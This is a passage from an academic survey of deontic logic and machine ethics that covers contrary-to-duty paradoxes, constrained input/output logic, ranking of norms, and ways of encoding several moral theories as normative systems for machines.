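In the first attempt, sentences 1 and 2 give Ot by axiom K, while sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t. The second attempt avoids the contradiction by putting sentence 3 inside the operator. But he goes in every ideal world, so "if he does not go, he does not tell them" is trivially true in all of them, and so is "if he does not go, he tells them". The third attempt has a similar fault. Because he does not in fact go, any conditional that begins "if he goes" is true.

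A fourth translation, □(a → Ot) and □(¬a → O¬t), makes both conditionals necessary. This version is consistent and no sentence is redundant. But Oa and O¬t now both hold, so in every ideal world he goes without telling them, whereas ideally he would go and tell them.

One can also use two operators, O₁ for primary duties and O₂ for secondary ones, so that O₁t and O₂¬t do not contradict each other. But there may be further rules for people who break a secondary rule, and still more for people who break those, so no fixed number of operators is enough. José Carmo and Andrew Jones also required sentences 2 and 3 to have the same form, because whether a duty is secondary depends on what else is in the code. Without sentence 1, sentence 3 is an ordinary conditional duty.

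### Keeping the output consistent with the facts

Chisholm's rules can be written as the norms (⊤, a), (a, t) and (¬a, ¬t), with a context K that contains ¬a. No rule is redundant, because each norm is a separate item in the code. The output can still be contradictory, because reusable output, which feeds obligations back in as conditions, yields a, t and ¬t.

*Constraints for Input/Output Logics* deals with this by applying only as many norms as the facts allow. In the formulas below, C is a set of constraints, and H is maximal if adding any other norm in G would bring the inconsistency back:

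- **maxfamily(G, K, C):** the maximal sets H ⊆ G for which out(H, K) is consistent with C.
- **outfamily(G, K, C):** the outputs out(H, K) of those sets.

In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) present the outfamily as the way to handle contrary-to-duty situations. In these situations C is K, because the facts are settled and advice that contradicts them is of no use. All that remains is to "make the best out of the sad circumstances", a phrase of Bengt Hansson's quoted by Pigozzi and van der Torre.

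For Chisholm's man, the method works as follows:

1. Any set that includes (⊤, a) yields a, which contradicts the fact ¬a. We therefore have to leave this norm out.
2. The other two norms can stay. Nothing now triggers (a, t), while the fact ¬a triggers (¬a, ¬t).
3. The only maximal set is therefore {(a, t), (¬a, ¬t)}, and its output is ¬t.

The one duty left is not to say that he is coming. For the gentle murderer, we similarly drop (⊤, ¬k) and keep (k, g), so Smith must kill gently. (If the operation is closed under logical consequence, the output also contains k, so Smith "must" kill Jones. This only repeats a settled fact, but it is an unfortunate way to put it.)

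Colombo Tosatto and colleagues also consider a weaker constraint, which requires only that the output be consistent. In Chisholm's example, this yields three sets, {a, t}, {a, ¬t} and {¬t}. They list only the first two, but their definition also yields the third. Two of the three include the obligation to go, although it is settled that the man will not. The weaker constraint is enough for dilemmas, but contrary-to-duty cases need the stronger one.

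Liao and colleagues argue that a violated obligation keeps its force but cannot prompt any immediate action. On this view, the man still did wrong, even though the stronger constraint removes the duty to go. We can record the violation by comparing the facts with the unconstrained output, which still contains a. A code therefore needs two calculations, one to determine which duties people have broken and another to determine what they should do now.

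The proof system in van Berkel's *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023) can explicitly derive that a norm is inapplicable, together with the reason. In his version of Chisholm's case, Billy does not help her neighbours. The output must be consistent with this fact, so the norm to help is inapplicable and any argument that relies on it fails. Someone who asks why Billy should not tell her neighbours she is coming can then also see why the argument that she should tell them fails.

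Constraints also affect what legislators can safely add to a code. Without constraints, reusable detachment derives (⊤, t) from (⊤, a) and (a, t), so enacting it would change nothing. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues show that under the stronger constraint, the addition gives Chisholm's man two sets of obligations, {t} and {¬t}. The original code made telling depend on going, but the new norm applies even to a man who stays at home.

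### The Möbius strip

Makinson's Möbius strip is a chain of norms in which the last norm requires the negation of the fact that triggered the first. Parent and van der Torre suggest reading it as rules about dinner invitations. If Alice is invited, Bob should be; if Bob is invited, Carol should be; and if Carol is invited, Alice should not be. The norms are (a, x), (x, y) and (y, ¬a), and the host has already invited Alice, so K = {⊤, a}.

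Under reusable output, the three norms together yield x, y and ¬a. The last contradicts the facts, so at least one norm has to go. Dropping any one of them is enough:

| Norms kept | Obligations |
|---|---|
| (a, x), (x, y) | Invite Bob and Carol |
| (a, x), (y, ¬a) | Invite Bob |
| (x, y), (y, ¬a) | None |

Each set of obligations contains the one below it. All three sets of norms are maximal, but their outputs differ in size because untriggered norms don't add to the output.

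Makinson originally thought that the host ought to invite both Bob and Carol. Later, he and van der Torre changed their definitions so that all three sets count as possible answers. Parent and van der Torre find no consensus about which is right. They also mention a reason to welcome the conclusion ¬a, namely that it shows the host should not have invited Alice. The weaker constraint of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues gives this result, since x, y and ¬a do not contradict one another.

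### More than one set of obligations

When there are several sets of obligations, one can accept only what they all share or choose one of them. For example, the cottage buyer owns the cottage and has a dog, so his duty to have no dog is excluded. Under reusable output, the remaining norms give him two sets of obligations. One requires him to have no fence, and the other requires him to have a white fence. Both also require him to have and carry an identity card.

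In the diagrams of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, the two sets share only the duties about the card. A full propositional language gives a better result, because both sets then also imply "no fence or a white fence". The buyer cannot satisfy both rules, but a green fence would violate both sets. Van Berkel's dilemma has the same structure. Joan must return a hammer she borrowed from Max, and she must prevent Max from hurting anyone. Max is at her door demanding the hammer to hit somebody with. The constraint is that she cannot do both. One set contains the obligation to return the hammer and the other the obligation to prevent the harm, and both imply that she must do at least one of the two.

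Separating the sets also prevents a dilemma from making everything obligatory. Bas van Fraassen suggested combining two obligations only if they are consistent with each other. From "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother", we could conclude "honour your father", which seems right. Parent and van der Torre show that this restriction is too weak if whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. Suppose p and ¬p are both obligatory, and let q be any proposition. Then "p or q" is obligatory because it follows from p. Since "p or q" is consistent with ¬p, we may combine the two into "¬p and q", which makes q obligatory. Constrained output blocks this argument because p and ¬p never belong to the same set.

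Accepting only the obligations common to all the sets can be too cautious. Suppose that Chisholm's man can still go to his neighbours but cannot tell them first because his telephone is broken. The norms are (⊤, a) and (a, t), and the fact is ¬t. We can drop either norm, so the possible sets of obligations are {a} and the empty set. These have nothing in common, so the man has no duty to go, merely because he cannot tell the neighbours first. Choosing one set does not help either, since he could choose the empty one.

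A natural correction is to discard any set contained in another. The man would then have to go, and the host would have to invite Bob and Carol. This works well for both examples, but it assumes that a longer list of duties is always preferable, which is less attractive once some norms matter more than others.

### Ranking the norms

A ranking of norms can reflect who issued them, when, or how specific they are. Ranking individual norms does not obviously settle how to choose between sets of them. In an example from Parent and van der Torre, the strongest of three commands requires p and q, the next requires ¬p, and the weakest requires ¬q. One can obey either the strongest command or both of the weaker ones.

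In his 2006 work on prioritised imperatives, Jörg Hansen favoured a method that Gerhard Brewka and Bernhard Nebel had developed. One starts with the strongest command and goes down the ranking, keeping each command compatible with those already kept. The command to do p and q is then kept, however many weaker commands conflict with it. If the ranking contains ties, one repeats the procedure for each way of breaking them, which may again produce several sets of commands.

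Horty's account treats norms as default rules, which hold unless something stands in their way. Roughly, given a proposed set of norms S, he classifies every norm in the code:

- It is triggered if its condition follows from the facts and the consequences of the norms in S.
- It is conflicted if the opposite of its consequence follows from them.
- It is defeated if a stronger triggered norm requires the opposite.

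S is acceptable if it contains exactly the norms that are triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated.

The two methods agree for many codes, but they give different answers to a puzzle that Horty introduced. In Parent and van der Torre's version, a priest orders someone to turn the heating on. A bishop, who outranks the priest, orders that the window be open. A cardinal, who outranks both, orders that the window be shut if the heating is on. The heating is still off.

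| Procedure | What to do | Whose order goes unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Always apply the strongest norm whose condition already holds | Heating on, window open | The cardinal's |
| Horty's | Heating on, window shut | The bishop's |
| Hansen's | Window open, heating off | The priest's |

The first procedure, which Parent and van der Torre call greedy, applies the bishop's order and then the priest's. The window is already open when the heating triggers the cardinal's order. This seems the worst answer because it leads directly to a breach of the most important order.

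Under Horty's definition, nothing prevents the priest's order from taking effect. That order triggers the cardinal's, which defeats the bishop's. Hansen's method first keeps the cardinal's order, which has no effect while the heating is off, and then adds the bishop's. It rejects the priest's because the three orders together would require the window to be both open and shut.

Both results are reasonable. Horty's is reasonable because the priest's order does not itself contradict anyone else's, and where two orders do clash directly, the higher one wins. Hansen's is reasonable because leaving the heating off satisfies both the cardinal and the bishop, whereas on Horty's view the priest's order indirectly defeats his superior's. The disagreement depends on deontic detachment. If the heating is already on, the cardinal's order applies to the facts, and all three procedures require the window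 to be shut.

(Hansen's answer, {window open}, is contained in the greedy answer. If we had discarded every set contained in a larger one, we would have lost it before looking at the ranking.)

A medical example from Parent supports the top-down method. The strongest norm requires a patient who receives chemotherapy to have a safe white blood cell count, which doctors maintain with a drug. A weaker norm requires chemotherapy when the patient's data call for it, and the weakest forbids it on the same data. If doctors can keep the count safe, they should give chemotherapy. If they can't, a procedure that compares only the two norms about chemotherapy still requires it. The top-down method first keeps the norm about the cell count, then rejects the norm in favour of treatment because it would create a duty that nobody can fulfil. This leaves the norm against treatment, and doctors do postpone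 chemotherapy in such cases.

Parent and van der Torre point out that the same pattern gives a different result for beliefs. Suppose students are usually adults, and adults usually have jobs. Learning that a student has no job is not a good reason to doubt that she is an adult. Beliefs need only fit the evidence, but someone choosing an action must also consider which duties it will trigger. A method that works for reasoning from evidence may therefore be wrong for reasoning about norms.

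### Ranking worlds

The main rival to a list of norms is the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse, where a conditional obligation depends on the best worlds that meet its condition. For Chisholm's man, the ranking from best to worst might be:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He neither goes nor tells them.
4. He tells them but does not go.

He goes in the best world. He tells them in the best world where he goes, and does not tell them in the best world where he stays at home. The first three sentences are therefore all true, and none follows from the others. SDL could not do this because it only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal. The ranking can also accommodate rules for people who break the secondary rule. But without factual detachment, we cannot conclude from his staying at home that he ought not to tell them.

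Horty raised a further objection about exceptions. You should not eat with your fingers, but you should if you are served asparagus. By the first rule, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall. By the second, people do so in the best worlds with asparagus. So the best worlds overall contain no asparagus, which implies that you ought not to be served any. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. The same reasoning would derive a ban on dogs from "no fence, but a fence if there is a dog". The cottage code does contain such a ban, but as a separate norm that the park could repeal.

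Parent's solution uses two rankings, one for how good a world is and one for how normal it is. Both depend on explicit lists of rules:

- **Goodness:** one world is at least as good as another if every obligation violated in the first is also violated in the second. A general obligation does not count as violated where a more specific one overrides it, according to the three tests that separate exceptions from violations.
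- **Normality:** this ranking uses expectations, such as "normally you are not served asparagus". The fewer expectations fail in a world, the more normal it is, and failures of more specific expectations count first.

To decide whether there is an obligation to do x given c, we then compare the most normal worlds with c and x to the most normal worlds with c but without x. The obligation holds if the first group contains a world such that no world in the second group is at least as good. In effect, we set aside unusual circumstances unless the condition mentions them.

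This gives the intended results for the table manners. You should not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you should eat it with your fingers. Asparagus itself is not banned, because eating it with your fingers violates no rule and is as good as eating something else with a fork. A rule about putting your napkin on your lap still applies when you are served asparagus, since the exception concerns only fingers.

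Parent also connects the semantics with constrained output. He rewrites each obligation as a norm whose condition excludes all its exceptions, so the rule about fingers becomes "if you are not served asparagus, do not eat with your fingers". He uses reusable basic throughput and requires the output to be consistent with the condition c. If there are no expectations about what is normal, x holds in all the best worlds where c holds exactly when x belongs to every set in the outfamily. He proves this by showing that a world where c holds is among the best exactly when it complies with all the norms in one of the maximal sets.

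The equivalence applies to the older definition of obligation, on which a proposition is obligatory when it holds in all the best worlds. For his own definition, Parent proves only that whatever belongs to every set in the outfamily is obligatory. The converse fails for dilemmas. If a code requires both p and ¬p and nothing resolves the conflict, Parent's definition makes each of them obligatory, but neither belongs to every set in the outfamily.

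The result connects two approaches that had developed separately, and Horty had described combining their strengths as an open problem. However, the operation that Parent uses treats norms as ordinary conditionals and facts as obligations. Given that Chisholm's man stays at home, it follows on both sides of the equivalence that he ought to stay at home. In the Möbius strip, the set that requires the host to invite Bob now also requires her not to invite Carol, because in ordinary logic, if Alice is invited and inviting Carol would rule out inviting Alice, it follows that Carol is not invited.

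The equivalence also leaves out the normality ranking, which preserves general rules that have exceptions. Without it, people eat asparagus with their fingers in some of the best worlds, so the general rule against eating with your fingers no longer holds when nothing is known about the dish. Priorities among obligations are missing too. Parent leaves them to future work and says a key problem will be relating a ranking of obligations to the ranking of worlds.

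## Writing a moral theory as a normative system

Most of the norms discussed so far came from park managers, monarchs and bishops, who can require almost anything they want. A moral theory also tries to explain why some acts are right, and its verdicts are supposed to follow from that explanation. Liao and colleagues nevertheless propose writing moral views in the same form as the cottage regulations. They want to represent every stakeholder, meaning any person or body with a say in how a machine behaves, and they expect stakeholders to hold different ethical theories or none.

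They claim that a normative system lets people set aside the theory behind the norms. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a company's lawyers can each supply a list of norms, and others can use the lists without deciding who is right about the foundations of morality. Because the lists are public, stakeholders can also examine one another's norms and object to them. Unlike a bare "yes" or "no", a norm includes a condition, so it gives at least one reason for its verdict that others can dispute.

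### A patient's threat

An invented case helps to test the claim. During a consultation, a patient talks to his doctor about attacking someone. The doctor can either alert the police or keep the secret. The norms are also invented, and real Kantians or medical associations might well write different ones.

There are three stakeholders. A rule consequentialist thinks doctors should follow whichever rules would have the best results if doctors generally accepted them. A Kantian thinks people may act only on principles that they could will everyone to act on. The third is a professional code written by a committee. All three lists contain the same regulative and permissive norms:

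- A doctor must keep secret what a patient says in a consultation.
- If there is a serious threat, the doctor may alert the police. (This permission creates the exception to secrecy.)
- If there is a serious threat, the doctor must alert the police.

The lists differ only in their constitutive norms, which settle what a serious threat is:

| Stakeholder | Counts as a serious threat | Does not count as one |
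|---|---|---|
| Rule consequentialist | Talk of an attack by a patient who has been violent before | Talk of an attack by a patient who has not |
| Kantian | Saying that he means to attack someone | Saying that he is afraid he will |
| Professional code | Saying that he means to attack a person he identifies | Saying so without identifying anyone, or saying that he is afraid he will |

Applying each list separately to four situations gives these obligations:

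| What the doctor knows | Rule consequentialist | Kantian | Professional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| He means to attack his brother and has been violent before | Alert the police | Alert the police | Alert the police |
| He means to attack his brother but has never been violent | Keep the secret | Alert the police | Alert the police |
| He is afraid he will attack his brother and has been violent before | Alert the police | Keep the secret | Keep the secret |
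| He means to attack someone he won't name and has been violent before | Alert the police | Alert the police | Keep the secret |

The consequentialist, the Kantian and the committee agree about a patient who means to attack his brother and has been violent before, but for different reasons. The consequentialist thinks silence about such patients would lead to more injuries, whereas reporting every angry remark would drive harmless patients out of treatment. The Kantian thinks a promise of secrecy cannot oblige a doctor to conceal a planned attack, whether or not the attack is likely. The committee wanted a test that doctors could apply quickly and courts could check afterwards. The three lists of norms leave out these reasons, which aren't needed to see that the lists agree.

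In the other situations, the stakeholders disagree about what the patient's words count as. If he has never been violent, for example, the consequentialist's norms yield "not a serious threat", while the other lists yield "a serious threat". This normative conflict leads to a moral dilemma about calling the police. Writing out the norms shows that the three disagree about whether a patient's past or his stated intention matters more, not about the value of secrecy. The brother can also see from the consequentialist's norms that she would have told nobody, and can ask her to defend that.

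So the claim holds for this case. The case is an easy one, however, because all three stakeholders already think in terms of rules.

### Turning expected values into rules

An act utilitarian judges each act by its own consequences, and so needs to know how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Norms don't contain this information. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, accept that each moral theory needs its own representation of a situation, and they illustrate the utilitarian one with a well-known dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission, or wait two hours for his next delivery.

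Each death counts as −10. If Hal takes the insulin now, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. The expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. If he waits for the delivery, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour and a 16% chance of surviving both, so the expected value is −8.4. Waiting an hour and then taking the insulin has an expected value of −8. An act utilitarian therefore tells Hal to take it now.

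The norm "if you have lost your insulin and your neighbour has some, take it" gives this verdict, but it is right only for these numbers. If Hal's own risk stays the same and Carla's risk of dying without her insulin rises from 25% to above 59%, he should wait. The norm therefore needs a further condition about Carla's risk, and another if the delivery might come early. Similarly, in the doctor's case, suppose an attack counts as −100 and a breach of confidence as −5, and alerting the police halves the chance of an attack. Alerting them is then better exactly when the chance of an attack without the alert is above 10%. If the police become less effective, the threshold rises and someone has to rewrite the norm.

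Compiling a utilitarian's views into norms means running the utility calculation in advance for every foreseeable kind of case and storing the results. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, point out that a duty not to lie is simpler for a computer to interpret than a duty to be truthful unless that would cause significant harm. To encode the second duty, someone must first decide which harms are significant.

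One shortcut is to use a single norm for each act, such as "if alerting the police would do the most good, alert the police". This represents act utilitarianism perfectly, but nobody can observe whether the condition is true. Something outside the normative system has to do the whole calculation and supply the answer as a brute fact. The other stakeholders could then no longer examine the calculation, which is the part they are most likely to dispute.

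A utilitarian can reply that people always rely on conclusions worked out earlier. John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea because they cannot stop to do the astronomical calculations. Act utilitarians who accept this comparison lose little by supplying a list of norms, provided they can revise it.

Liao and colleagues admit that their approach covers only situations that stakeholders predict, but they argue that this limit is not unusual. People sometimes find out only afterwards that they have done something immoral, and no legislature foresees every danger. Legal practitioners interpret the law, and legislators amend it when a new threat appears. Stakeholders can amend their norms in the same way while the machine is offline.

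A list of norms can be amended as law can, but it is harder to interpret for new cases. A judge can apply an old statute to a new kind of case by asking what the statute was for. A list of norms does not include its purpose, so it may not cover the new case until someone amends it. In the design of Liao and colleagues, the machine runs its ordinary program when no stakeholder regards a situation as morally sensitive. It would therefore treat a moral problem that nobody had foreseen as if it were not a moral problem.

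### The same norms from different theories

If two theories lead to the same norms, their normative systems are identical. Rautenbach and Keet describe a smart home that reasons on behalf of a family and detects the teenage daughter smoking marijuana where it is illegal. They apply four moral theories to the case, and under three of them the house should inform the police. The utilitarian reason is that public safety outweighs the harm to the family. Under divine command theory, which takes right acts to be those that God wills, the only relevant commandment is the one against lying, and an honest family should not mind the police knowing. The Kantian reason is that nobody could will a world in which people report crimes only when it suits them. Under the fourth theory, egoism, the house should tell the parents instead. The other three theories all produce the same norm, "if there is illegal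 smoking, inform the police".

Working backwards from a system to its theory can also be hard. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines, meaning systems with some form of ethical theory built in. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the machines by theory, but after several rounds of discussion they still could not agree on four of the papers, even though papers usually explain a system more fully than a list of norms would.

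This loss of information makes agreement easier. The Kantian and the utilitarian can agree to call the police without settling their philosophical dispute, as committee members often do. But the loss matters when the norms have to change. Suppose research shows that reporting violent patients leads to more attacks because such patients then stop seeing doctors. The rule consequentialist would have to rewrite her norm about reporting them, while the Kantian could keep his because he never relied on predictions. An engineer with only the two lists of norms could not have known that one of them depended on the research. Similarly, Rex's permission to hunt on Saturdays made a difference only once the law changed.

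The natural remedy is to attach the reason to the norm. Liao and colleagues say that norms can come with reasons supporting their enforcement. With a note reading "because reporting prevents injuries", the engineer would know which norms to review after the research came out. But the logic would not use the note, so a person would have to review the norms.

The norms also omit purposes. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that rules about actions cannot distinguish a company that reduces pollution out of duty from one that does so for public relations. Under the norm about serious threats, the verdict is likewise the same for a doctor who wants to protect the brother and one who wants to be rid of a difficult patient. A Kantian cares about that difference, but a system that advises people can often ignore it, since the advice to call the police is the same for both doctors.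 The omission is more serious in a system meant to judge people, whose designer would have to add purposes to the conditions of the norms.

### Can morality be written down?

Particularists have a more radical objection. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, argues that moral thought does not depend on principles. In his view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. The patient's request for secrecy is normally a reason for the doctor to say nothing, but if he asks for secrecy so that he can take his brother by surprise, the request becomes a reason to speak.

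A defender of norms can add that case as an exception, since normative systems allow exceptions. Particularists reply that the exceptions have their own exceptions and the list never ends. Someone with good judgement recognises a new exception when they meet it, an ability that can't be written down as a list.

The best reply is probably that this is true of morality in general but doesn't matter much for a limited task. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) think rule-based methods are best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the contexts of decisions. They also acknowledge that general ethical guidelines depend on context for their meaning, and that engineers can implement them only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. A hospital might accept such a reduction for decisions about confidentiality, where the same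 few problems keep coming up. It would be much less reasonable for a household robot that could face almost any situation.

A particularist could be one of the stakeholders, since she could fill in a table of situations and verdicts without stating any principles. But she would object that every row describes a type of situation, and that some detail missing from the description could reverse her verdict. So the table would represent her past judgements well, but it would represent her future judgements only to the extent that new cases resemble old ones.

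Some Kantians also doubt that one can list duties, although they believe in principles more firmly than anyone. Rautenbach and Keet note that Kant did not think a complete list of duties was possible, and expected people to apply his test each time they faced a moral decision. Olson shows what a formal version of the test looks like. Its input is a maxim, which has the form "I will do this act for this purpose". Karli, for instance, considers promising to repay her friend Jan, with no intention of doing so, in order to get money to travel. The test then has these steps:

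1. Replace the particular people with variables, so that the maxim becomes a universal law: everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody.
2. Imagine a world in which that law holds.
3. Ask whether the act would still achieve its purpose there. Jan would not believe the promise in such a world, so Karli would get no money.
4. If the act no longer works, it is impermissible.

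(Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. Olson chooses this interpretation because it also covers violent acts such as murder, which people could still commit in a world where everyone did so.)

The prohibition on false promises is the output of this procedure. A normative system stores only the output, so it cannot test a maxim that nobody thought of. A norm also pairs a circumstance with an act, whereas Olson's maxim pairs an act with a purpose. His maxim leaves out circumstances because people might otherwise tailor their maxims to get the verdict they wanted.

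Olson also objects that writing lists of rules assumes people can enumerate their moral intuitions. A rule against causing harm, for example, would condemn a surgeon for cutting into a willing patient. A system with permissive norms can handle this example with one line, "a surgeon may operate on a willing patient". The general objection is stronger, because someone had to think of that line. But Olson's test also requires some enumeration, since it needs enough non-moral background knowledge to work out, for instance, that Jan would stop believing promises. Predicting how everyone would behave in an imagined world seems no easier than listing the exceptions to confidentiality.

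### Whose words?

In the doctor's case, the three lists were easy to compare because they all used the term "serious threat". Liao and colleagues assume that stakeholders share one language, with the same basic sentences and the same contraries. Each stakeholder is responsible for its own norms but has to write them in that shared language.

The choice of terms may favour one theory over another. "Threat" suggests a danger, which is what the consequentialist cares about. The Kantian would rather ask whether the patient is trying to make the doctor a party to his plan, but has to express this in a term that fits it badly. The list of contraries can also be biased. Somebody decided that alerting the police and keeping the secret exclude each other, but a consequentialist might have suggested warning the police about the brother's safety without naming the patient.

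Theories about character are harder to write as normative systems than either of these. A virtue ethicist asks what a courageous or compassionate doctor would do, and the answer may concern how she speaks to the patient as much as whether she picks up the telephone. Charisi and colleagues consider character-based theories less useful for machines because they do not specifically address the morality of individual actions. A normative system can include the norm "act with compassion", but someone must then write constitutive norms that list which acts count as compassionate. Much of virtue ethics is about why no such list is adequate.

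The obvious reply is to add more terms to the shared language. The definition allows the language to include "serious threat", "party to a plan" and "compassionate", and stakeholders can ignore the terms they do not need. Each stakeholder could define their own institutional terms from brute facts that everyone accepts, such as what the patient said and whether he has a record of violence.

Giving each stakeholder a separate vocabulary makes the representation fairer but less informative. If the consequentialist concludes that there is no danger and the Kantian concludes that the doctor is a party to a plan, their institutional facts do not contradict each other. Nobody would detect a normative conflict, and the disagreement would appear only when one said "keep the secret" and the other "alert the police". Separate vocabularies also stop one stakeholder's norms from building on another's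 conclusions. A sensible compromise is to let stakeholders use their own terms and then ask them which terms exclude each other, though they would then have to understand more of one another's theories than abstraction was supposed to require.

### Storing the theory itself

Rautenbach and Keet keep much more of the theory. They object that an earlier system by Liao and colleagues stored only moral values specific to a situation, so that each new kind of situation would need more of them. Their alternative is a computer file that describes a whole theory in a few kilobytes. It has three layers: a general template for ethical theories, a base theory such as utilitarianism, and a particular person's version of it. The file records, among other things:

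- the person, family or business on whose behalf the machine reasons
- whether actions or their consequences matter more
- who or what deserves moral consideration, such as humans, other animals or nature
- how far to discount requests from people who are drunk or otherwise under some influence
- the theory's principles, each of which labels something as good or bad

Base theories differ in how much a user may change them. Utilitarianism has five principles, one for each level of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and a user who does not value love may delete the principle for love. Christians may add to the commandments but not remove any, and nobody may alter the Kantian principles.

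A file that describes a moral theory records whether animals matter and whether consequences do, which a reader would have to guess from a list of norms. In principle it also applies to situations that nobody foresaw, because it is not tied to any particular situation. However, another program has to derive a verdict from the file, and most of the moral reasoning happens in that step. Rautenbach and Keet consider Mia, an injured alcoholic who is drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. They argue that under the egoist's file the robot should refuse, for the sake of her health, and that under the Kantian's it should serve her, because refusing would treat her as a mere means to the robot's own end of healing her. Another Kantian could argue from the same file that Mia is too drunk to choose freely, and that refusing respects her as a rational person. Both arguments fit the file, which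 contains only the label "mere means".

Norms require the stakeholder to commit to an answer. "If a patient is drunk, do not serve alcohol" is crude ethics, but everyone can see what it requires. Norms also allow exceptions, unlike the principles of Rautenbach and Keet, who fear that one exception to the rule against lying would lead to another until nothing was left of the rule. When two principles conflict, their model supports only telling the user that it cannot reach a decision.

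### Weighing theories by credence

A different tradition starts from moral uncertainty, which *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) explains, following William MacAskill and colleagues, as uncertainty about moral questions rather than about the facts. Someone may know exactly what will happen if she calls the police and still not know whether Kant or the utilitarians are right. On this approach, each theory gives every available act a number, its choice-worthiness, and the decision-maker has some credence, or degree of belief, in each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, write the simplest rule as a weighted sum:

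value of an act = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …

Here C₁ is the credence in the first theory and W₁ the choice-worthiness of the act according to that theory. One then chooses the act with the highest value. (The definition in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) has the same form, but credence there measures how far a society advocates a theory.)

Take the patient who means to attack his brother but has never been violent. Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.6 in rule consequentialism and 0.4 in Kantianism, with these scores:

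| Act | Consequentialist score | Kantian score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the police | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Keep the secret | 0 | −10 | −4 |

She thinks the consequentialist is more likely to be right, but she should alert the police because the Kantian objects more strongly. Two lists of norms could not express this difference in strength, because they would contain only an obligation to keep the secret and an obligation to alert the police.

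The weakness of this method is that its result depends on the scale each theory uses. If the Kantian had used a scale ten times smaller, silence would score −1 instead of −10, its weighted sum would be −0.4, and the doctor should keep the secret. Nothing in Kantianism determines which scale is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman think that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology may be impossible to compare. A theory that uses enormous numbers can also determine every decision even if hardly anyone believes it, a problem called fanaticism.

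They try to solve this by giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence alone, whatever its scale. In one method, which they call Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to cast over a series of decisions, and its votes are weighted by its credence. A theory can then cast all its votes for the act it ranks highest, so a good compromise that no theory ranks first may never win. A theory may also cast as many votes when little is at stake as when a great deal is.

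Their other method, variance voting, rescales the scores so that each theory's scores vary by the same amount. If the doctor had only this one decision with two options, rescaling would erase the information the numbers were meant to add. Each theory would score one option +1 and the other −1, and the doctor would follow the theory with more credence. The method does better over many decisions, because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variation across all the situations the agent might meet. A theory that scores the options almost equally in most situations then has more influence in the few where its scores differ widely.

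Norms need no common scale, and they show what each verdict depends on. This helps a lot when stakeholders do not trust one another, because a hospital can dispute the claim that a threat must identify a victim, but can hardly dispute a score of −10. The two approaches also address different problems. Credences describe how one decision-maker divides her belief among theories. A stakeholder such as the patient has a say because the decision affects him, and it would be odd to give him less say because the doctor found his moral theory improbable.

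### Ranking, deliberating and classifying

Kolker and colleagues use probabilities for outcomes, but stakeholders rank the moral theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. The system accepts numerical utilities from one theory and yes-or-no duties from another. It compares acts by how their outcomes would be judged in hindsight. An outcome is open to criticism if it violated a theory that the outcome of another act did not, and the chosen act was more likely to violate that theory. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because it took a reasonable risk, whereas making the beauty product would mean missing a chance to save lives. The system picks the act with the smallest probability of justified regret.

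This method seems the most faithful of these to act utilitarianism, and it does not require a Kantian to invent numbers. However, it requires a model of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A doctor whose patient has made a threat rarely has such a model, but can apply norms to what the patient said.

Yaacov (2025) argues in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that conflicting positions can all be morally acceptable in a single case, because morality itself is complex. He rejects the idea that moral disagreement is mainly uncertainty about which theory is correct. He criticises systems that contain several theories but let only one decide each case, and systems that add up scores. His example is Mr Johnson, a care-home resident with severe cognitive impairment who resists essential treatment and endangers himself and others. Concern for the consequences suggests sedating him at once,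 respect for his autonomy counts against it, and virtue ethics requires empathy and rules out harsh restraint. Yaacov prefers a response that draws on all three, combining just enough sedation to relieve Mr Johnson's distress with gentle guidance and reassurance.

Selecting one obligation from three lists of norms would produce this response only if somebody had already included it in the lists. Yaacov wants a system that deliberates in natural language and can detect that it has misunderstood the situation, within limits that exclude indefensible positions. Such a system would answer the particularist better than any list, but he presents it as a conceptual framework, and stakeholders could not check its conclusions in advance as they can check norms.

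Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, describe each case as a mixture of consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, in proportions that add up to 1. They trained a classifier on 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 more specific theories, and report an accuracy of 88.89%. They had too few real cases for some of these theories, so they used a language model to write more. The mixtures can distinguish different reasons for following the same norm. Withholding information, for example, might reflect a wish to prevent harm, respect for an institution's rules or care for a vulnerable person. The accuracy figure measures how often the classifier identified the theory behind a case, not how often it judged correctly what was right. The classifier might identify the doctor's reasons for silence as mostly deontological, but she would still have to decide whether to call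 the police.

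## Reaching one decision from several normative systems

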